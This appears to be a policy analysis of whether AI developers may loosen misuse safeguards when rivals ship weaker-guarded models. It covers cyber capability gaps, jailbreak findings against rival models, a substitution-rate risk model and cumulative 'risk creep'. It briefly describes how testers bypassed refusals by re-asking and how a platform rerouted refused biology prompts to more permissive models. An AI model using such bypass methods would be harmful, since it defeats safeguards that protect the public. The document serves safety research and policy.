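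The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated the gap more directly, but only for cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short tests of individual skills. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI cautioned that the gap might not keep narrowing, because two closed models released in April had made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured.

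In July the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that it was still well behind the top American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes K3's results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best models achieved it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Less than two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench.

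K3 is still dangerous. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a small, poorly defended simulated network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. But a rival's model can be dangerous and yet give much less help than the model whose safeguards a company wants to relax.

More recent evidence supports this. In November, VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models still trailed their American rivals in new tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

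The claim of equal ability is therefore most plausible for a company's older models. Based on AISI's figures, Anthropic could reasonably have argued in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2 helped about as much with short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. It could not have argued this about its newest models. But commercial pressure to relax safeguards is likely to be strongest for the newest model, because the company most wants to sell that one.

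There is much less public evidence for biology. A 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, placed Chinese systems three to twelve months behind American ones overall. Huxiu's Chinese summary, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), says the report also noted that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent. But R1 dates from early 2025, and Hong and colleagues point out that such tests do not capture hands-on skill or how beginners use a model. AISI also warns against applying its cyber findings to other subjects. This evidence therefore does not establish either that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in biology or that they have caught up.

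### Why successive frontier models are not equivalent

AISI's test of December 2026 is the best evidence that even a gap of a few months can be decisive.

AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, failed every time. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, with an unrelated infrastructure fault stopping the twelfth.

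The test conditions favored the models. AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do with the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no defenders were watching the network and that a setup error gave Astra a head start. Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The conditions make the test a poor guide to how often Astra would succeed against a well-staffed company, but they matter less for comparing the models if all three had the same advantages. Turning off the safeguards makes the test more useful here, because a company considering relaxing them needs to know what its model could do without them.

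Models released close together can differ in how much they help attackers. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra within months of each other, but attackers with an unguarded Astra would succeed against a network like Zero Energy, where attackers with an unguarded Sol would fail. If a rival offered an unguarded model exactly as good as Sol, that would be no reason to lower Astra's safeguards against attacks on networks.

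Simpler tests can miss this difference. The security testing company Irregular also compared the two models, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports much smaller gaps on individual tasks. Astra succeeded in 100 percent of simulated network attack tasks and Sol in 94 percent. The figures were 100 and 85 percent for finding and exploiting software flaws, and 52 and 51 percent for evading detection.

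Small differences between models on individual steps can become large differences in how often they complete an attack, because a complete attack involves many steps. If an attack has 20 steps and allows no retries, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would finish it in about 82 percent of attempts. At 94 percent per step, the success rate falls to about 29 percent, and at 85 percent, to about 4 percent. Real attackers can retry, so these figures only illustrate the effect. Still, a company that compared two models only on separate skills could call them equivalent when only one could carry out the attack.

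Irregular also found that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A later model could therefore make another jump in ability, and an unguarded rival that had only caught up with Astra would then be a poor comparison again.

The official capability levels are also too coarse for this purpose. OpenAI assessed Sol as High for cybersecurity but could not rule out Critical for Astra even in preliminary tests, so its levels did point to a difference between those two models. But OpenAI's clause can apply whenever a rival's model reaches High, and two models at that level might differ greatly in ability. Even two versions of the same model can differ. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in the institute's tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version completed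 it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to be confident about that difference, but the newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had solved. A finding of equal ability should therefore name the exact versions that the testers compared.

### Whether the rival's safeguards are weaker in practice

Public tests of Chinese open-weight models suggest that their safeguards against cyber misuse are weak. Kimi K3 tried to develop attacks when UK AISI and CAISI asked it to. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Anyone with the weights can often train away the refusals too.

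A company that tests a rival's model only with direct harmful requests can wrongly conclude that the model is well protected. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3 percent of such requests but with up to 99.4 percent under a simple attack. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned more generally that the behavior and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

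Testers can also mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Beam's developers avoided this in several of their biological tests by recording refusals separately from wrong answers. Otherwise, a company might conclude that a rival's model can't do something it only refused to do, and miss what an attacker could get from it after a jailbreak.

For a fair comparison, testers have to put the same effort into attacking both sets of safeguards. OpenAI's figure of 91.5 percent refusals for Astra comes from its own collection of cyber jailbreaks, so it can't be compared directly with the K3.1 Pro result. No company's safeguards are perfect, as the jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 showed, so the comparison should measure how much time, skill and risk of discovery each system adds for an attacker. A rival model whose safeguards fail only after days of expert work doesn't give the same help as one whose safeguards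 fail within minutes.

### Who can reach the rival's model, and for how long

Access to a rival's model can change quickly, as it did with Kimi K3. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled the model in mid-July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. For a short time, someone without a subscription might have been unable to use it. Moonshot then released the weights under a custom license, according to TechInformed, so other organizations could run K3 on their own equipment. A competitor's assessment of access from the first week would soon have been out of date.

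Access also depends on the attacker. K3 is a very large model, and running it privately takes far more equipment than most individuals own. A well-funded team could do it, but a beginner would probably need a company that hosts the model. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns beginners, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns well-funded teams, so the same release could pass the access check under Anthropic's policy and fail it under OpenAI's.

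Price is unlikely to deter many people. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run of its 32-step network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The number of people who use a model is a poor measure of access, because an attacker needs only one copy. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, had only a tenth as many downloads from the website Hugging Face in its first month as DeepSeek-R1 had in its own, but it was still available. The low number might mean that fewer hosting companies offered it and fewer attackers had heard of it, which could affect whether they would switch. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. It would be even harder for a competitor to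 learn how many attackers use them.

How long a rival's model stays available depends mainly on how its developer released it. As AISI stresses, a developer cannot recall published weights, because people can keep copies and pass them on. The developer of a hosted model, however, could add a classifier, tighten account checks or withdraw the product at any time. A company that had relaxed its own safeguard to match that model could then restore the safeguard, but it could not take back the answers it had already given.

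### What rigorous confirmation would require

OpenAI does not explain what it would take to "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The phrase should mean more than the review of public evidence that section 4.2 of its framework calls for. Given the evidence above, a company could reasonably have to do the following:

- Before any testing, it names the attackers, the dangerous task and the baseline, and states how large a difference between the models would count as material.
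- It gives both models the same tests with the same budget. These include complete attacks as well as separate skills, some questions that are not public, and tasks hard enough that neither model gets a perfect score.
- It attacks both sets of safeguards with equal effort and records refusals separately from failures.
- It shows how the attackers it has named would get the rival's model, and what that would cost them.
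- It records the exact versions it compared and repeats the work when either model, or its safeguards, changes.
- It asks an outside body to check the result, since the company has a commercial interest in finding that the models are equal.

Even a thorough comparison would establish less about a company's own model than about the rival's. OpenAI tests its own models with almost no refusals and with the best available supporting tools, and it treats the result as a minimum because users may later find ways to get more out of a model. A minimum is enough to show that a rival's model, such as K3, can complete a particular attack. But the company also needs to know the most that its own model could do for an attacker, and no test can establish that. Sol and Astra might have looked similar on the older 32-step attack, but the difference became clear when AISI built a harder test. A company might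 therefore confirm that a rival matches its model on every test it has and still release help that nobody could get from the rival.

Much of the other evidence depends on whether the rival has released its weights:

| Evidence | Open-weight rival | Hosted rival |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability without safeguards | The company can test it | Hidden unless the rival provides special access |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | The company can test it | Only partly testable, and the rival may ban the accounts |
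| Monitoring and investigations | None on private copies | Known only to the rival |
| Number of attackers using it | Unknown to everyone | Partly known to the rival |
| Future availability | Permanent | The rival can change it at any time |

A company can confirm far more about an open-weight rival than about a hosted one, but in cybersecurity, open-weight models clearly trail the frontier. A hosted rival might be closer in ability, but the company would see only its public behavior. If the rival's model answered a dangerous question, the company could not tell whether the rival had no safeguard or had flagged the account and begun an investigation.

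Government testers can fill some of these gaps. AISI examined the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, access that a developer is unlikely to give a competitor, and it expects to test leading models from other companies. If AISI ran Zero Energy on a rival's model under the same conditions, OpenAI would have much better evidence for a claim about equal ability than it could produce alone. But AISI could not measure how many attackers had used the rival's model, how many had succeeded or how many the rival had caught. The rival has some of that information in its records, but nobody has it for private copies of an open-weight model.

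## Estimating how much risk one relaxation adds

The harm from relaxing a safeguard depends on what attackers do after a company's model blocks them and how often they then succeed. The company may not know this even if it has confirmed that a rival's model is nearly as useful to attackers as its own and less well protected.

### The argument for relaxing, premise by premise

It is easy to hear the argument for relaxing a safeguard as "everyone else is doing it", but the strongest version is more careful. It has five premises:

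1. A misuse safeguard is worth having only for the attacks it prevents.
2. A rival's model offers the same dangerous help with weaker safeguards.
3. Attackers who are blocked know about the rival's model and can switch to it easily.
4. Those who switch succeed about as often as they would have with the company's model.
5. The safeguard has real costs, such as obstructed vaccine research, and the company could use the money and staff time to prevent more harm in another way.

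A company can test the second premise by comparing the models, and it can count the costs in the fifth, but the third and fourth are about people it mostly cannot observe.

*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, rejects the first premise. It imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that finding a second laboratory just as careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about aviation, where a company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

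Both comparisons involve accidents, whose risks add up. Two leaky laboratories are about twice as likely to start a pandemic as one, and passengers who die on one airline would not otherwise have died on the other. Misuse can work differently, because an attacker who needs only one tool may do no more harm when a second is available. The argument is therefore more plausible for misuse than for harms such as bad medical advice, which grow with the number of people using a model.

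This answers the comparisons but not the moral objection. Someone might believe that a company should never help a person plan a mass killing, even if another company certainly would. They would reject the relaxation however small the estimate of added risk. But the estimate matters a great deal to anyone who accepts the first premise.

### From open models to companies' own safeguards

The argument became prominent in early 2024, when researchers and policymakers were debating whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, objected that much of the research on the dangers did not establish what risk open models added. For example, an open model might accurately describe a dangerous pathogen, but a web search might too.

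One proposed analysis of marginal risk has six steps. A researcher names the threat, describes the existing risk and the existing defenses, and looks for evidence that open models increase the risk. The researcher then asks how easily society could defend itself against the new danger, and states the uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, they judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let people without editing skills produce them.

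The approach spread quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge the dangers of openness. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) repeated that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. But it noted that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the alternatives.

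Kapoor and colleagues asked what an open model adds to a world that already has closed models and search engines, whereas a company that uses this reasoning to relax a safeguard is asking what a closed model's safeguards still achieve in a world that has open models. They found that most studies had not shown an increase in risk. This does not show that there was none, though the company may be tempted to take it as reassurance. They also warned that their framework was not a complete basis for release decisions, partly because it did not weigh benefits against risks.

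Other researchers soon worried about how companies would use the idea. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally supports measuring how much AI adds to an existing danger such as cyberattacks. But it warns that if companies also consider the risk they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to make open releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. This objection mainly concerns repeated decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score for risk tolerance because the third version of the company's framework let it justify deployments by comparison with competitors.

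Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors, some only implicitly. Their criticism of the argument is the most useful because they accept the intuition behind it and then examine the conditions it depends on. For misuse risk to stay the same after a relaxation, attackers would have to know that the rival's model could help them and be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable. An attacker might choose a famous model over a more permissive one they have never heard of, and an open-weight model can be hard to run.

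### A simple model of one relaxation

A short calculation with seven invented numbers shows how much these conditions matter. It covers the serious attack attempts that start with the company's model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Serious attempts that start with the company's model in a year | 100 |
| b | Share blocked before the relaxation | 0.95 |
| c | Share blocked after it | 0.60 |
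| q | Chance of success with the company's model | 0.02 |
| r | Chance of success with the rival's model | 0.015 |
| z | Chance of success with neither | 0.005 |
| s | Substitution rate, the share of blocked attackers who move to the rival's model and continue | 0.7 |

The number of successful attacks that the relaxation adds is then:

**Added successes = N(b − c)[q − sr − (1 − s)z]**

The first part, N(b − c), is the number of attackers the relaxation affects. The old safeguard would have blocked 95 attackers and the new one blocks 60, so 35 more get the company's help and the other 65 are unaffected.

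The term in square brackets is the change in each of those 35 people's chance of success. With the company's model, the chance is 2 percent. Under the old safeguard, 70 percent of them would have gone to the rival's model and had a 1.5 percent chance. The other 30 percent would have had a 0.5 percent chance, an average that includes people who would have given up. The weighted average of the two groups is 1.2 percent. The relaxation therefore raises each person's chance by 0.8 percentage points, which adds 0.28 expected successes across the 35 people.

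Counting all 100 attackers gives the same answer. Before the relaxation, the five who get through account for 0.10 expected successes and the 95 who are blocked account for 1.14, a total of 1.24. Afterward, the 40 who get through account for 0.80 and the 60 who are blocked account for 0.72, a total of 1.52.

The argument for relaxing describes a special case in which every blocked attacker switches to the rival (s = 1) and the rival's model is just as good (r = q). The part in brackets is then q − q, so the relaxation adds no risk, however many people it lets through. The next table shows how the result changes as the example differs more from that case.

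| Share who switch (s) | Rival equally good (r = 0.02) | Rival somewhat worse (r = 0.015) | Rival much worse (r = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 0% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The relaxation adds 0.18 successes if the rival's model is somewhat worse, even if every attacker switches to that model. It also adds risk when the rival's model is equally good, unless every attacker switches.

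With no rival at all, the relaxation would add 0.53 successes, so the rival in the original example cancels a little less than half of the added harm. That share is the substitution rate multiplied by the rival's uplift as a fraction of the company's own. The rival's model raises an attacker's chance of success by 1 percentage point over having no model, and the company's raises it by 1.5 points, so the fraction is two-thirds. Multiplying by the substitution rate of 0.7 gives 47 percent. A company that wants to claim that 90 percent of the harm would happen anyway needs both numbers to be very high, for example about 95 percent each. Evidence that the rival's model is nearly as good supports a high uplift fraction but not a high substitution rate.

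The formula can also give a negative answer. If the rival's model is better than the company's, blocked attackers may switch to the more dangerous tool. This could happen when an old model competes with a newer, unguarded one.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in fatal heart attacks adds far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in fatal shark attacks. In the example, the relaxation increases successful attacks by 23 percent, or 0.28 a year. If each successful attack killed 1,000 people, the relaxation would add 280 expected deaths a year. If each did only a few thousand dollars of damage, the same increase would hardly matter.

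### Finding real values for the model

Companies have some evidence about most of these numbers, but it often measures something slightly different.

Safeguard tests usually report the share of requests that a system blocks, whereas b and c are shares of whole attempts, so a company can't simply put its test score into the formula. An attacker can keep rewording a request. If a classifier stops 90 percent of disguised requests and someone tries 20 unrelated disguises, the chance that at least one gets through is 88 percent. Bans and monitoring cut such efforts short, and one answer may not be enough for an attack, so the share of attempts blocked could be well above 12 percent.

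*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate an attack's chance of success with and without AI. It starts with an attack in which nobody uses a language model, estimates each step from historical rates, case studies and expert judgment, and then estimates how much AI adds. The researchers also tested one of their cybersecurity reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him. A company could test its own experts the same way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small businesses.

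This work could help a company estimate q and z. It is much less useful for estimating r and s, because it compares a world in which attackers get no significant benefit from AI with one in which they all use it fully. A company deciding whether to match a rival needs to know what happens when attackers lose access to one model but can still use another.

### What the model leaves out

The formula leaves out the possibility that a block leads the company to investigate the attacker. Suppose these investigations stop one in ten blocked attackers altogether, including those who would have moved to the rival. The relaxation would then add 0.32 successes instead of 0.28, because the company would start fewer of them.

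A block can also delay an attacker, which has some value even if the attack eventually happens. The formula counts someone who spends two months finding a rival's model and learning to run it as if they had switched immediately. During those months, a software company might fix the flaw the attacker planned to use, or the police might find the attacker.

The number of attempts might change too. Some attackers do not know that any AI model would help them, and they could learn this from a well-publicized relaxation. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any adjustment publicly creates this risk, although secrecy would be worse for accountability. Suppose the news attracts 20 more people who would otherwise have used no model. With the example's other values, they would add another 0.20 successes, bringing the total increase to 0.48.

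Attackers can also use several models together, so relaxing one model's safeguards may let them get help that neither that model nor the rival's could give alone.

All these omissions make the formula understate the added risk, but averaging over different kinds of attacker can make it overstate the risk. Suppose ten of the 100 attackers are specialists, all of whom would switch to the rival's model if blocked. They succeed 11 percent of the time with the company's model, 10.5 percent with the rival's and 5 percent without either. The other 90 are beginners, two-thirds of whom would switch. They succeed 1 percent of the time with the company's model, 0.5 percent with the rival's and never without either. The averages are the same as in the original example, but the relaxation adds only 0.23 successes. Beginners account for more than nine-tenths of that increase, because the specialists would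 have done nearly as well with the rival's model. A company should therefore estimate the effect separately for each kind of attacker it worries about.

### What people do when a model blocks them

The substitution rate is the hardest of these numbers to measure. The best public evidence is in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which includes cases where the company could see what people did after its safeguards stopped them.

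One case strongly supports the claim that people switch to another model. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that sold dozens of life scientists access to AI models in regions where Anthropic does not offer its services. The platform's developer had programmed it to send a request to a competitor's model whenever Claude refused it.

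Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and wrote a test to check that prompts Claude would normally reject didn't reach it. For refused requests on this platform, the substitution rate was probably close to 100 percent. The scientists didn't have to know which other model would answer them, because one developer had set up the routing for all of them.

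The same case also shows that a block can be useful even when people switch. The block led Anthropic to investigate and uncover the whole platform, and Anthropic shared its findings with other affected AI companies and government authorities. If the classifier had been off, the first request might have gone unnoticed.

A second case supports the opposite conclusion. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, including mutations associated with airborne spread. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so all of the exchanges, thousands of messages in total, took place on two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and much less useful than what its stronger models would have provided.

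Anthropic concludes that the classifiers greatly reduced the help available to the researcher, which is true if the researcher had no better model elsewhere. But Anthropic could not see whether the researcher also had an account with a rival, and its conclusion is convenient for a company that wants to show that its safeguards work. Still, the researcher kept using inferior models for weeks, which shows that a blocked user will not always go straight to the best alternative.

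Other people stayed with the model that had blocked them and tried to get around its safeguards. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons hid its purpose and split its work across many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through. When a rocket test firing apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a user in Iran who was building surveillance software. The safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller pieces.

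These people's behavior suggests that some attackers prefer a model they know, even a difficult one, to a more permissive alternative. But their persistence sometimes worked, which gave them less reason to switch, so their behavior does not show what they would have done if Claude had refused everything. A group of Russian-speaking criminals tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all of which failed. The group evidently did not think the models it already had were just as good.

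### What one company's records can show

Anthropic's cases show that attackers respond to blocks in several ways, but they can't be used to estimate s. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical misuse. They also include only people whom Anthropic caught misusing Claude. Someone who went to an open-weight model first would not appear, nor would someone who never came back after Claude refused them once.

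That last group makes the estimate hardest, because a person who gives up and a person who moves to a rival both leave an inactive account. Suppose a company blocks 100 attackers. It sees 30 of them keep trying its own models, finds signs that 10 have moved to a rival, and loses track of the other 60. The substitution rate could be anywhere from 10 to 70 percent. In the earlier example, the added successes would range from 0.49 at 10 percent to 0.28 at 70 percent.

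The biological cases also involve an unusual group, working scientists who had colleagues, money and, in some cases, a commercial service that helped them avoid restrictions. Several had state support, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. A beginner acting alone might be much less likely to find another model and much less able to use it. The report therefore provides little evidence about the attackers that OpenAI's High threshold in biology was written to address.

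*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that only one of the cases involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models, and in that case a company was copying a model's abilities. Anthropic had put stronger biological safeguards on its recent models, which may have kept attackers away. But Fable 5 had been available for no more than three months by the end of the period that the report covers, so attackers had much less time to misuse it and Anthropic had less time to catch them.

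Two companies could estimate how many blocked users move between their hosted models by comparing the accounts one has blocked with new accounts at the other. They could not do this for private copies of an open-weight model, which nobody monitors. A company could also pay testers to attempt a harmless stand-in for an attack, block them partway through and watch what they do next. Until someone has done such work, a company should calculate the added risk for a wide range of substitution rates, and should not relax a safeguard if the case for relaxing it depends on a rate near 100 percent.

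### A court's view of perfect substitution

The US Bureau of Land Management once made a similar argument about coal. It had approved four leases that would extend the life of two Wyoming mines, which together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. It claimed that refusing the leases would not change national carbon dioxide emissions, because the same amount of coal would come from elsewhere.

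In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this reasoning as a "long logical leap". Closing the mines would reduce the supply of coal, which could raise its price and make other energy sources more attractive, so other mines might replace much of the coal but not all of it. According to E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*, the court found the agency's "perfect substitution" theory contradicted basic economic principles. It ordered the agency to revise its analysis but left the leases in place.

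The ruling concerned an agency's duties under environmental law and does not bind AI companies. It probably also carries less weight in environmental law than it did, because the Supreme Court told lower courts in May 2025 to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews, and Thomas (2025), in *Thus Far, Lower Courts are Honoring the Supreme Court's NEPA Course Correction*, found that they were doing so. But the ruling's economic point still holds. A more expensive or troublesome alternative will usually replace only part of what people lose.

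The court also noticed that the agency had contradicted itself. The agency acknowledged that the region's coal was cheaper than coal from elsewhere and that replacements would probably cost more, but denied that losing the cheaper coal would affect demand. An AI company could easily make the same mistake. If its sales staff tell customers that its model is faster, easier to use and more capable than the rival's, its safety team needs a good explanation of why attackers would not notice the difference.

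## How separate relaxations add up across companies and over time

A company can estimate the risk of one relaxation correctly and still be misled, because other relaxations come before and after it. If each of ten successive relaxations raises the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack by 3 percent, the risk ends up about 34 percent higher. The total is more than 30 percent because each increase after the first applies to a risk that has already grown. The tenth relaxation adds 3.9 percent of the original risk, even though the company making it can truthfully report a 3 percent increase.

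*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises stating increases in absolute terms, which is useful here too. If the yearly chance of an attack started at 1 percent, it would rise to 1.34 percent. The chance of at least one attack within ten years would rise from 9.6 to 12.7 percent, though no single company would have decided on that increase.

Five companies that each relaxed a safeguard twice a year would make ten relaxations in one year. If each relaxation raised the risk by 3 percent, the original risk would double in less than two and a half years. *Marginal Risk is BS* describes a hypothetical in which ten companies each add 1 percent in a month, for a total of about 10 percent. If they continued at that rate for a year, the risk would more than triple. The post also points out that a company can avoid a limit on individual changes by splitting a large change into smaller ones. Under a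 policy that forbids any change that raises risk by more than 5 percent, a company could divide a 15 percent increase into three changes of just under 5 percent each.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this problem "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model may look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make total risk grow exponentially. Growth would be exponential if each decision added a fixed percentage to the current total, but there is good reason to think the increases might shrink.

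### When the increases shrink

A commenter on *Marginal Risk is BS* made this objection with an example about losing control of AI. It assumes that each developer has an 80 percent chance of building a system that could kill everyone and a 10 percent chance of making that system safe enough, and that the outcome depends only on the first developer to build such a system. The chance of disaster is then 72 percent with one developer, 86.4 percent with two and 89.28 percent with three, so the third developer adds less than three percentage points.

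Misuse could follow the same pattern, since the first unguarded model may give attackers most of what they need. If the first relaxation added 3 percent to the original risk and each later one added two-thirds as much as the one before, the total increase would never exceed 9 percent. The post's author accepted that the original arithmetic was too simple.

But the commenter's numbers also show that companies can each analyze their marginal risk correctly and together still leave out most of the danger. Each of the three developers could take the other two as given and correctly conclude that it adds 2.88 points. Those three contributions add up to less than 9 points, while the total risk is more than 89.

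The increases would probably shrink if ten companies relaxed safeguards on equally capable models in the same week. They are less likely to shrink if the relaxations are spread over several years, because later ones would apply to more capable models. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest network test shows how much one new model can add. Williams and colleagues also think a second risky model would probably give attackers some additional benefit.

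### How the baseline falls

One company's weaker safeguards can also directly lead its rivals to weaken theirs. In this invented example, companies A, B and C block 95, 80 and 60 percent of dangerous requests. Each company's policy lets it lower its rate to five percentage points above its weakest rival's. A newcomer later releases an equally capable model that blocks 20 percent. The last column assumes that A, B and C each receive 100 dangerous requests.

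| Stage | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | Requests that get through at A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95% | 80% | 60% | 65 of 300 |
| A and B respond to C | 65% | 65% | 60% | 110 of 300 |
| All three respond to the newcomer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 225 of 300 |

Company A has given up 70 points of protection. At every step, A and the other companies each stayed "more protective" than the rival they cited. C could relax only after the newcomer arrived, because its two original rivals were stricter. The last column overstates the added harm, since some of the people A used to block would have gone to C or the newcomer. Even so, one careless release has led three other companies to drop most of their protection.

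Williams and colleagues call such a sudden fall a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. They distinguish it from a "boiling frog" effect, in which many small increases go unnoticed, as in the series of ten relaxations. Critics of OpenAI's clause saw signs of both. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, as saying that the clause was a sign of a coming race to the bottom and that OpenAI had been eroding its promises "little by little".

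Two companies that both keep the promise to stay more protective cannot undercut each other, so in the example the fall stops five points above the newcomer. But this works only if companies measure safeguards accurately, and Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own protections and underrate their competitors'. If two companies each overrate themselves by seven points, one that believes it leads by five points actually trails by two. Starting at 65 percent, they could take turns falling to 63, 61 and 59, and reach 45 after ten moves, each believing throughout that it was the more careful.

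Comparison with rivals can also push standards up. They fall in the example because each company compares itself with the rival that has the weakest safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Under such a rule, a safer generation of trains sets a higher standard for the next. Anthropic's promise to make a significant effort to catch up with markedly better safeguards works similarly.

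### Whether a limit on overall risk would stop the fall

OpenAI's clause separately requires that a relaxation not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Whether this would stop a series of relaxations depends on the date from which the company measures the increase. Suppose "meaningfully" means by more than 5 percent, and each relaxation adds 3 percent. Every relaxation would be allowed if the company measured from just before that relaxation, but the second would be blocked if it measured from before the first.

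| Relaxations so far | Increase since the previous one | Increase since before the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 3% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 3% | 34.4% |

All ten relaxations pass if each company compares the risk with the level just before its own decision, but the second one already fails if every company uses the level before the first relaxation.

OpenAI does not give a date for its baseline. In its clause, it acknowledges that a rival's careless release could significantly increase the baseline risk, which suggests that the company would measure any further increase from that higher level. On this reading, the limit would reset after every careless release and do little to prevent a gradual rise in risk.

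A fixed date is necessary, but companies also have to decide whose actions count. If they count everything since that date, one rival's release could use up the whole 5 percent, and companies couldn't use the clause in the situation it was written for. If each company counts only its own relaxations, six companies could each add 5 percent, and the total would again rise by 34 percent. The limit would work best if it covered all the relaxations companies made in response to one another, starting from a date before the first one. A company that acted late would then have little or no room left.

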